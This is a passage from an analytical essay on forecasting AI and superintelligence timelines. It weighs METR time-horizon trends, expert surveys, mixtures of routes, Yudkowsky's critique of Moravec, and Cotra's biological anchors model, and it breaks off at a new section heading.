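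Errors in the time horizon matter much less than errors in its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or just over four months at the latest rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks, since they would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

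The same multiple of task length can add different amounts of difficulty, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for them than a 2-minute one. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who estimates the doubling time partly from models that were progressing from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks will overestimate how fast time horizons will grow beyond 30 minutes.

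The forecast also assumes that the current paradigm continues, since every model in the record belongs to it. It uses the date as a proxy for whatever made these models better, such as larger training runs and improved algorithms. If those sources of improvement run out, progress will slow. METR fits an exponential because it matches the data much better than a straight line does. But an S-shaped curve also looks exponential in its early part, before it levels off, and METR notes that tiny differences in the early data can lead to very different final levels. So the trend may be excellent evidence about the next doubling but not enough to tell whether there will be six more.

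Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning. This method works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a promising research direction is harder to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A year-long project usually involves many such decisions, so extrapolating to 2,000 hours assumes either that present methods will spread to work that is hard to check, or that it will not matter much if they don't.

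*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which means that ability on real work is doubling more slowly. This is a more serious problem for the forecast than a fixed ratio would be, because a factor of 33 is five doublings and would only put real work about a year and a half behind the benchmarks.

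Short-range forecasts from this trend have been fairly accurate. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, but warned that the new estimate was very uncertain and could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original median, although the comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks by then.

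Forecasters can also extrapolate several trends and check whether they give similar dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate when a company would rather have its research done entirely by AI systems than by the best human team working without AI. They extrapolate three trends: the quality of AI systems' research judgement, employees' reports of how much AI helps them, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. The resulting dates range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

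That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the trends describe the same paradigm over the same short period, and several rely on data from one company. A single obstacle could break them all. The group's own model had also just missed badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance to AI speeding up AI progress as much as the group now thought it had. They moved their forecasts earlier, as most people would, but underestimating the speed-up still counts against the model.

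### Expert judgement

An expert can weigh base rates, trends and other evidence together without having to explain how. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest surveys of AI researchers. In their 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues point out how far both dates had moved since the 2022 survey, when they were 13 and 48 years later.

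The wording of a question also has a large effect. A survey can ask for the year by which there is a 50 per cent chance of some level of AI, or it can ask for the chance by a particular year. Anyone with a consistent timeline would give matching answers. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The median for machines that outperform people moved by that much between the two surveys. Framing does not explain this change if both surveys used the same wording, but the effect suggests that many respondents had no settled timeline and made up an answer when asked.

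Forecasts on public sites have moved in the same direction. On Metaculus, which combines predictions from the public, the date for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now, so a run of revisions towards earlier dates is a sign that people have been too slow to update. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same few surprises, such as the release of ChatGPT, affected everyone's forecasts at once. Sarma and colleagues add that some individual forecasters have occasionally moved their dates later.

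Superforecasters consistently do well in forecasting tournaments, often better than specialists. They gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so in July of that year. This result shifts credibility towards anyone who gave a higher probability, although one such miss does not prove bad judgement, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 times. If another forecaster had seemed equally reliable beforehand and had said 20 per cent, the result would make that forecaster nearly nine times as credible as the superforecasters on this kind of question. It is unclear how far this carries over to superintelligence, because winning an Olympiad gold medal is a narrow, precisely defined achievement, and the deadline was only a few years away.

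More recent forecasts give much earlier dates than the survey medians. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues at RAND mentioned credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, who expected AGI within one to four years. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. Both groups follow AI closely, but neither is a random sample, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found AI companies or spend their careers forecasting it. Almost nobody has a track record on the question itself because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field lacks forecasts that have already come due.

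Survey respondents who give a date for superintelligence have usually imagined a route to it, even if the survey does not ask about one. Surveys of AI researchers mostly reach people who work in the current paradigm. Other groups hold very different views of the routes, as Bostrom and Müller found when they asked about brain emulation. The median date therefore combines forecasts that assume different routes, in unknown proportions.

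Survey forecasts are hard to revise when the survey does not record which route to AGI each respondent expected. Suppose a survey gives a median of 2047 and researchers then discover that present methods cannot produce AGI. Respondents who were relying on those methods should move their dates much later, while those who expected a new paradigm need hardly change theirs. An outsider cannot tell which respondents are in each group, so the survey has to be run again.

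### Mixtures of routes

A forecaster can avoid that difficulty by giving each route a separate estimate. The usual tool is a hazard, which is the rate at which something happens among the cases where it has not happened yet. If three independent routes have constant hazards of 10, 3 and 0.5 per cent a year, the combined hazard is their sum, 13.5 per cent. The chance that none has succeeded after t years is e^(−0.135t), and the median wait is the time at which that chance falls to one half:

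Median wait = ln 2 / (h₁ + h₂ + h₃) = 0.693 / 0.135 = 5.1 years

The median is 6.9 years with the leading route alone and 19.8 years with only the other two. These hazards are invented, but they show where ignorance of the route is harmless. A forecaster who had never heard of the two slower routes would be off by less than two years, while one who included all three but was wrong about the leading route could be off by nearly fifteen.

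The calculation treats the leading route as certain to work eventually. A more realistic forecaster might think it equally likely that the route has a hazard of 20 per cent or that it can never succeed. The average is still 10 per cent, but the forecast changes:

| Assumption | Median wait | Wait for a 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 5.1 years | 17 years |
| Leading route only | 6.9 years | 23 years |
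| Two slower routes only | 19.8 years | 66 years |
| All three, but the leading route has even odds of never working | 6.7 years | 46 years |

Doubt about whether the leading route works adds only 1.6 years to the median arrival time, because the route would produce superintelligence quickly if it works at all. But the same doubt nearly triples the time before superintelligence becomes 90 per cent likely. Two people can therefore agree closely on the median while one has far more reason to plan for a long wait.

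Waiting gradually resolves the doubt. Suppose a forecaster gives a route a 70 per cent chance of working and, if it works, a hazard of 20 per cent a year. Ten years pass without success. If the route cannot work, that was certain to happen. If it can, there was only a 13.5 per cent chance of waiting so long (e^−2). The new probability that the route works is:

(0.7 × 0.135) / (0.7 × 0.135 + 0.3) = 0.24

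The forecaster should now put the chance that the route works at 24 per cent, and the chance that it succeeds in the next year at about 5 per cent, down from 14. If another route has had a steady 3 per cent chance of succeeding each year, its share of the combined yearly chance has risen from 18 to 38 per cent. Slower routes matter more to the forecast the longer the leading one fails. Continued failure also changes Davidson's weights on different ways of counting trials.

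Ten years without success count against a route only if people were seriously trying it, so ten years in which nobody scans a human brain are little evidence against emulation. Partial progress is also evidence. The current paradigm has not produced superintelligence, but it would be a mistake to lower its probability every year for that reason while ignoring what its models had learnt to do.

Constant hazards are a simplification too, and a poor one for brain emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how the chances for that route change over time. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the outcomes. Anders Sandberg's assumes that emulation arrives when the last of three things is ready: affordable computing, a scanner and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model. For each of 100,000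 imagined futures, the program:

1. picks how much biological detail the emulation needs, and so how much computing;
2. picks a budget between a million and a billion dollars;
3. picks a future for the price of computing, by fitting a curve that eventually levels off to randomly chosen past data;
4. starts serious research on scanning at some point in the following 30 years;
5. picks how long the scanner and the neuroscience take from that start, with far more uncertainty about the neuroscience.

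If emulation ever arrives, the median date is 2064, with a 2.4 per cent chance that it comes before 2040, a 25 per cent chance before 2053, and a 75 per cent chance before 2080. The implied annual hazard is about 0.1 per cent until 2040, 2 per cent from then until 2053, and nearly 4 per cent for the decade after that. Using the long-run average hazard from the beginning would greatly exaggerate emulation's chance of coming first.

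Computing arrived last in 56 per cent of the futures, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. This affects how much warning people would get. If computing is the bottleneck, researchers will emulate small animals first and then larger ones, and the world can watch their progress. If neuroscience is the bottleneck, success may come suddenly in a field that most people think has stalled. There may also be a large hardware overhang, meaning enough computing power already in place to run a great many emulations almost immediately.

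In Sandberg's model, too, the chance of success can change a lot while the expected date changes little. In a fifth of the futures, computing never becomes good enough for emulation. When he used another historical data set for the price of computing, that share rose to 51 per cent, but the median date for the successful futures moved only from 2064 to 2059. He did not estimate the chance that emulation is impossible for some deeper reason, such as brains doing something that no computer can. He also warned readers to take the results "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

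Sandberg's model covers only emulation, but it leaves open how engineers will build the scanner and the computers. A forecaster could build a similar model for each route and add them to the mixture, although each would need its own guesses. The routes also share some requirements, so treating them as independent makes the forecast too confident, as with Vinge's argument.

A mixture also needs some probability for routes that nobody has listed. Vinge's 1993 list did not separately include brain emulation, which is one of Bostrom's five routes. A list of AI paradigms would probably be much less complete, because it would have to include promising methods that nobody has invented yet.

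If the forecaster adds 1 per cent a year for unlisted routes, the median wait under the three hazards above falls only from 5.1 to 4.8 years. If the leading route turns out not to work, the same addition lowers the median from 19.8 to 15.4 years. The allowance matters most when the leading route has failed, and the unlisted routes then deserve a larger share of belief, because the failure of the listed routes is no evidence against them.

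Choosing a probability for the unlisted routes is largely guesswork. Davidson's 0.27 per cent a year is one candidate, because it does not depend on knowing which method will succeed. But his figure covers every way the field of AI might succeed, including the routes already listed, so using it for the unlisted ones counts some routes twice. It also leaves out unlisted routes that begin outside AI. Unlisted obstacles are just as hard to estimate, and a forecaster who reserves probability for unknown routes but none for unknown obstacles will get dates that are too early.

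## The case that a date requires knowing how it will be built

A forecast that mixes several routes needs a timeline for each, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can supply one. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue aimed mainly at Cotra's model, he accepts that AGI will arrive "eventually", because people keep working on the problem and making progress, and human brains show that a solution exists. He can believe this without knowing the design or who will build it. But he argues that a date depends on several facts at once, and that ignorance of any one of them can ruin the forecast.

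### Three factors

According to Yudkowsky, three things determine when AGI arrives:

- the computing power available, which has grown steadily enough to extrapolate;
- knowledge of how to build minds, which grows at a rate nobody knows how to measure;
- the computing power required at any given level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

If H(t) is the computing available in year t, K(t) is the state of knowledge and R is the computing required, AGI becomes possible in the first year when:

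H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

H rises as hardware improves, and the requirement R falls as knowledge accumulates, so the two lines will eventually cross unless they level off first. But the date depends on how far apart they are now and how fast R is falling, which a graph of H doesn't show.

Yudkowsky does claim to know something about R. He is confident that people who understood minds well enough could build one as capable as a human's with less computing than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do much of its work in parallel. A fast computer can imitate parallel work by doing the steps in sequence, but a slow parallel machine cannot generally imitate fast serial work. This suggests how low the requirement could eventually go, but not how much people must learn before it gets there.

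Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke he calls "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is exactly true and the cleverest person alive has an IQ of 190. If the minimum is now 200, someone will be able to destroy the world in 15 years. If the minimum is 195, that will take seven and a half years, and if it is 260, 105 years. Someone who knows the law but not the present minimum can tell that the danger is growing, but not whether it is close. He adds that combining several baseless guesses about the minimum does not produce a sound one.

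### Moravec's forecast

Yudkowsky's main example is Moravec's forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec compared the human retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, and estimated that matching the retina would take a billion operations a second. He scaled this up to 10 trillion for the whole brain, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec therefore predicts strong AI for about 2010, but only the hardware arrives on time.

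The hardware forecast was good. Supercomputers had reached the target by 2004, earlier than the 2008 date Yudkowsky gives. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, reported that several already exceeded 10 trillion operations a second, including one that Virginia Tech had assembled from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

But Moravec did not predict strong AI for 2010, and his deadline has not passed. Readers who checked his book pointed out below Yudkowsky's essay that he expected machines to equal humans in 40 years, which means 2028, and a $1,000 personal computer to have the same computing power by 2030. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted him as expecting robots with human intelligence to be "common within fifty years".

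The example still shows, more narrowly, that by 2004 researchers had machines as powerful as Moravec's estimate of the brain, but nobody knew how to make them intelligent. Yudkowsky describes how little people could do with extra computing at the time. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize in 2007, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models. Training one much larger model would not have helped, because nobody had a reliable way to turn more computing into better results. Moravec also had no reason in 1988 to expect that training an AI system would take vastly more computing than running it.

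His later estimates show how much else a date can depend on:

| Year of estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | What Moravec expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | Enough hardware in about 10 years, with spending on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Machines equal to humans in about 2028 |
| 1991 | 10 trillion | Robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040 |
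| 1999 | 100 trillion | Robot brains starting to rival human intelligence by 2050 |

His estimate of the brain's power rose a hundredfold in 25 years. If computing power doubles every year, that increase explains a delay of less than seven years, but his dates moved by decades. One reason was a lack of money. The Apollo-sized project never happened, and the computers AI researchers used stayed at about a million operations a second until around 1990. So even available computing is harder to forecast than Yudkowsky suggests, because it depends on how much people will spend as well as on the price.

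Robin Hanson pressed Moravec on the role of knowledge long before Yudkowsky's essay. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he noted that if computing alone set the pace, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying faster machines for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have human-level AI in year 20. Cutting them to 125 and spending the savings on computers could bring it forward to year 17, and cutting them to ten, to year 14.

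Moravec did not believe the last figure, because ten people could not do enough trial and error. Hanson answered that the model had to include how many trials it would take to develop AI and how quickly people and machines could run them. Moravec did not have these figures, so he could not use his model to predict a date.

The date Moravec gave in 1988 may still turn out to be about right. Lifland and colleagues think AI may well be able to automate all white-collar work before then. But Moravec's idea of human equivalence included seeing and moving, and robots are further behind. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he listed neural nets among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s and expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robotics. Like Vinge, he could be right about the date despite having misjudged the technology. That would be only weak evidence for his way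 of forecasting, since some forecasts will be right by luck, and he had moved his date to 2050 by the time he wrote *Rise of the Robots*.

### Flight and the atomic bomb

Yudkowsky argues that people foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons but not when they would arrive. He writes that two years before each arrived, people were saying it was fifty years away.

Flight fits this description. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It and some other accounts give Wilbur's figure as a thousand years. The supplement also quotes a New York Times article published ten weeks before the flight. Its writer reasoned from how long a bird might need to evolve wings, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to build a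 flying machine. By then the Wrights had made hundreds of controlled glides and were preparing a powered machine. Anyone who knew their design could have made a far better forecast than the newspaper did.

The comparison with the bomb is less accurate. By Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that there was perhaps a 10 per cent chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and he started the first one in December 1942. But physicists predicted the bomb's date well years ahead. In November 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that an all-out effort could produce bombs in three or four years. The first test came three years and eight months later. A British committee had been too optimistic that summer, expecting enough material for a bomb by the end of 1943.

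The American committee knew roughly how a bomb would work, but not which method of making the explosive material would succeed. The Manhattan Project later pursued several methods at once. This supports Yudkowsky's view that forecasting a date well requires some knowledge of the design, but it also shows that forecasters can do so without knowing important parts of the route.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish projects that need mostly "grind", meaning hard work and money, from those that need an insight nobody has had. People can often predict grind reasonably well. Video games, for example, come out late, but rarely by a huge margin. By late 1941, much of the remaining work on the atomic bomb was grind. A forecaster who predicts when AI will arrive by extrapolating hardware progress must show that the remaining work is grind too, and Armstrong and Sotala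 found that many did not try to show this.

Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. Davidson's base rate for notable conjectures, about 1 in 170 a year, implies an 8 per cent chance of a proof in the 14 years after Armstrong and Sotala wrote. That chance is meaningful, but the rate gives no reason to expect the proof in 2026 in particular. Claude's role also complicates the distinction, because when AI systems can produce insights, new knowledge depends partly on computing power.

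### The record of past predictions

Armstrong and Sotala took 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 and reduced each to a single year. The predictions often disagreed by fifty years or more, so many must be badly wrong no matter when AI arrives. About a third predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later. They found no support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

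The paper also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, which suggested that expertise was useless. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert, so Moravec and Good appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong divided the predictions again:

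| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so the difference does not show that AGI researchers know more.

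Also, not all early researchers expected quick success. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, who split roughly evenly on whether human-level AI would take 20 years, 50 years or more than 50 years. The median answer pointed to 2022, as AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes, which was too early, but not absurdly so. Yudkowsky was more optimistic in 1999. Then a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that could improve itself to superintelligence.

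Forecasts of particular abilities have sometimes done much better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey in which 352 experts estimated when AI would reach milestones such as writing high-school history essays. Only one of the forecasts that had come due missed the experts' 90 per cent range, because AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. The reviewer was much less impressed by the 2022 follow-up survey. Still, the 2016 result is evidence against Yudkowsky's suggestion that people can rarely predict when anything new will happen more than two or three years ahead. But those milestones were precisely defined, and most were much closer to existing systems than AGI was.

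AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes that individual dates are often wrong by decades, but that the predictions may still be informative as a group. This evidence is a good reason to distrust a narrow range of dates, but a weaker reason to ignore forecasts altogether.

### A policy for short warning

Yudkowsky concludes that people without special knowledge should adopt "a general policy which doesn't get more than two years of warning". They may get less warning if they do not watch closely for signs. He accepts that a few researchers may know enough about coming methods to forecast better, but would expect them to prove it with bold and accurate predictions about the near future.

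Yudkowsky and Soares keep the same position in their supplement. They write that AI progress might take another ten years or a breakthrough might come tomorrow, and that there is a strong chance nobody will know until it is too late for governments to act. In a companion page, *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, they say that minor adjustments to current techniques might be enough. Yudkowsky was more doubtful in 2021, when he suspected that just enlarging the GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3's level.

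The two-year figure is a rule of thumb drawn from a few inventions, and the atomic bomb shows that informed people sometimes have more than two years' warning. The figure is useful as a precaution, but a planner who relies on it is also making a forecast. Not knowing the date does not settle how much to spend on preparing now, because that also depends on what the preparations cost and how long they take.

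### Choosing a distribution anyway

A forecaster who doesn't know how much computing AGI requires can still give a timeline, though a wider one. Suppose the requirement lies between today's computing and a trillion times more, with each factor of ten equally likely, and that better hardware and methods together close the gap by a factor of ten every two years. AGI then has a 42 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and the median wait is 12 years.

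Yudkowsky would ask where the upper limit came from. If it were a trillion trillion times today's computing, the chance within ten years would fall to 21 per cent and the median wait would double to 24 years. Both calculations are correct, but the answer depends on a limit the forecaster had little basis for choosing.

Even so, anyone who acts has to give some weight to different dates. A student who starts a six-year degree in order to work on AI safety is betting that AGI will not arrive before they graduate. Yudkowsky accepts this and admits that his own behaviour implies a median arrival date well before 2050, but he objects to replacing such intuitions with the output of a model he considers baseless. Armstrong, Sotala and a colleague later studied five famous AI predictions, and Armstrong, in *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, lists the superiority of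 models over expert judgement among the lessons. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's preference, although a model that measures the wrong quantity can still be worse than an intuition.

Uncertainty is also no reason to expect AGI later. Yudkowsky imagines a forecaster so unsure of the date that their median estimate is 50,000 years away. That forecaster would have to be about 99 per cent confident that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which almost nobody could justify.

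Another reply is that computing power is more useful for forecasting than Yudkowsky allows. In the comments on his essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that computing power deserves the most attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the labour devoted to AI has grown by only a few. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that even a constant number of researchers adds to knowledge every year.

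The commenters compared the contributions of hardware and software to computer chess. Better software would have let someone win the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing, while cheaper hardware would have cut the cost of winning to far less than a thousandth. By that measure, hardware mattered more. But no practical amount of hardware would let the 1995 software play as well as programs from 2015. More computing is a good guide to progress while existing methods keep improving with scale, but a poor one if those methods can't reach the goal.

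Forecasters can now partly avoid estimating hardware, knowledge and the requirement separately by measuring what AI systems do, because METR's time horizons reflect all three together. The horizon that AGI requires is still unknown, but this may matter less because horizons are growing so fast. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would take only two years longer to reach a horizon of 200,000 hours than one of 2,000. However, if AGI needs an ability that METR's tasks do not test, no horizon will mark its arrival, and Yudkowsky's objection applies in full.

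His argument is therefore stronger against distant dates than near ones. He points out that AGI that arrives within a few years may well use methods some researchers already understand, while AGI that arrives decades later will probably use methods nobody knows yet. A forecaster can check a near date by studying what existing systems still cannot do, but there is no such system to study for a date like 2060.

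## Dating arrival by costing one route: the biological anchors model

A forecaster can take a middle position between Yudkowsky's and that of forecasters who leave the route open, by choosing one route that would plausibly work, estimating its cost, and calculating when somebody could afford it. If another route turns out to be quicker, AI will arrive sooner, so the date is still useful as a rough upper limit on the wait. The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, which forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, rather than superintelligence. It estimates the cost of training a very large neural network by comparing it with brains, genomes and evolution.

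### Bostrom's estimate from the brain

Bostrom made a simpler estimate in the 1998 paper in which he defined superintelligence. He multiplied the brain's 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second along each connection and 5 bits per signal, to get roughly 10^17 operations a second. Moravec's work on the retina suggested a figure a thousand times lower, 10^14. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines that powerful, and argued that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

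The hardware arrived on time, and by 2022 Japan had a supercomputer that could do 10^17 operations a second, as Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten (2022), but nobody had a human-level AI to run on it. Bostrom had estimated the computing needed to run a brain-like network, and hoped that the network could learn as a child does, from cameras, microphones and conversation with adults. Like Moravec, he had not allowed for the far greater amount of computing needed to train it.

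He also wrongly doubted that backpropagation, a training method that adjusts each connection in a network according to its share of the error, would work for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train practically all large neural networks. His deadline for superintelligence, about 2033, has not passed yet.

### How much computing the training would take

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) also estimated the cost of training transformative AI (TAI), by which she meant AI that could raise economic growth about tenfold, from 3 to 30 per cent a year. She measured training compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) and estimated how many would be needed with the methods of 2020.

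She started from an estimate that the brain does about 10^15 FLOP a second. Engineers might design less efficient systems than evolution did, so she allowed the model ten times as much, 10^16. Judging by existing neural networks, a model of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute is then:

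Training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

Cotra estimated from existing systems that the number of examples a model needs is its number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, multiplied by 1,700. By this estimate, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

The length of an example is harder to estimate. Cotra called it the effective horizon length, meaning roughly how much experience it takes to tell which of two similar models is better. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while feedback for one learning to run a company might take years.

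Cotra illustrated the calculation with a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed that it would run on 10^11 FLOP a second, have 3 × 10^9 parameters, and need an hour of play per example:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so Cotra was not surprised that nobody had built such a model.

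The horizon was her biggest uncertainty for a transformative model. She thought a long horizon might be necessary because the model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability by selecting among animals over generations, so training might need examples that last months or years. But short examples might be enough if skills learnt on brief tasks carry over to long ones, or if people can reward steps they expect to help later. She therefore made three estimates for a brain-sized network, with short, medium and long horizons.

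She added three estimates that start from other biological quantities:

- The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain does by the age of 32. A billion seconds at 10^15 FLOP a second makes 10^24. Cotra raised this a thousandfold because AI systems need far more experience than people. GPT-3, for example, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years.
- The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computing as the brain-sized network but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.
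- The evolution anchor is the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10^21 animals alive at a time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP a second. Over 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^41 FLOP.

She then lowered the probability of any requirement that companies could already afford, since somebody would probably have built a transformative model if one were that cheap. This raised the median for the lifetime anchor from 10^27 to 10^28. Each weight in the table is her probability that the anchor best describes the minimum computing needed.

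| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1,000 times a brain's computing to age 32, before the adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | About 32 seconds per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Parameters equal to bytes in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | About 9 hours per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | About a year per example | 10^38 | 15% |
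| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More computing than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

Some later accounts give other values. Alexander's 2022 summary, for instance, has 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36 for the three networks.

Cotra chose the weights by judgement, but she gave reasons for them. She doubted the genome anchor because it implied that a model the size of a mouse's brain that could quickly learn video games would cost less than $3 million to train, and several attempts to build such models had failed. She gave the lifetime anchor the least weight because AI systems consistently need many more examples than people do. The long-horizon network was her cautious default, and she thought there was an 80 per cent chance that it or something cheaper to train would work.

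### When somebody could afford it

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used in AI, describes the framework as treating computing as a key bottleneck to progress. So the remaining step is to find when the computing that a developer can afford catches up with the requirement. This depends on three trends:

- Spending. The most expensive training run by 2020 had cost about $1 million. Cotra expected $1 billion by 2025, then a doubling every two years up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest economy's output.
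- Hardware. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she expected that to double every 2.5 years.
- Algorithms. She expected better methods to halve the computing needed for the same result every two to three years.

Multiplying the three together gives effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The figures below come from a simplified version of the calculation, which assumes that algorithms improve twofold every 2.5 years and the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. Cotra's full model also limits how far hardware and algorithms can improve.

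| Year | Largest training budget | FLOP per dollar | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 times | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10^18 | 64 times | 1.3 × 10^31 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1,024 times | 4.6 × 10^34 |

On these figures, a developer could afford the median short-horizon network just before 2035 and the median medium-horizon network just before 2045. When Cotra combined all the anchors, she got a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. The probability cannot go above 90 per cent, because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was high enough.

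The median is close to thirty years after 2020, which made Yudkowsky suspicious. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he cites a rule attributed to Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and suggests that with so many adjustable inputs in the model, its author could reach that answer. Alexander was also uneasy, because the anchors span many orders of magnitude, yet four of the six gave dates between 2030 and 2070 in his own version of the model.

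These dates agree partly because effective compute grows exponentially. In the table above, the medium-horizon network needs 3,000 times as much computing as the short-horizon one but becomes affordable only ten years later. If growth were slower, the dates would be much further apart.

The model gives different dates for different inputs. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median earlier, to 2040. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that predictions from a forecasting tournament put the model's median later, at about 2090. So two groups can agree on the route and the structure of the model and still forecast dates fifty years apart.

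Alexander tested the model by changing several inputs at once, which moved the median forecast only from 2052 to about 2065. But some of his changes offset others. He slowed hardware progress from a doubling every 2.5 years to one every 3.5, and sped up algorithmic progress to a doubling every 1.5 years. Together these rates give slightly faster growth than Cotra's, so the small change in the median does not show that the growth rate is unimportant.

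### Whether the costed route has to be the real one

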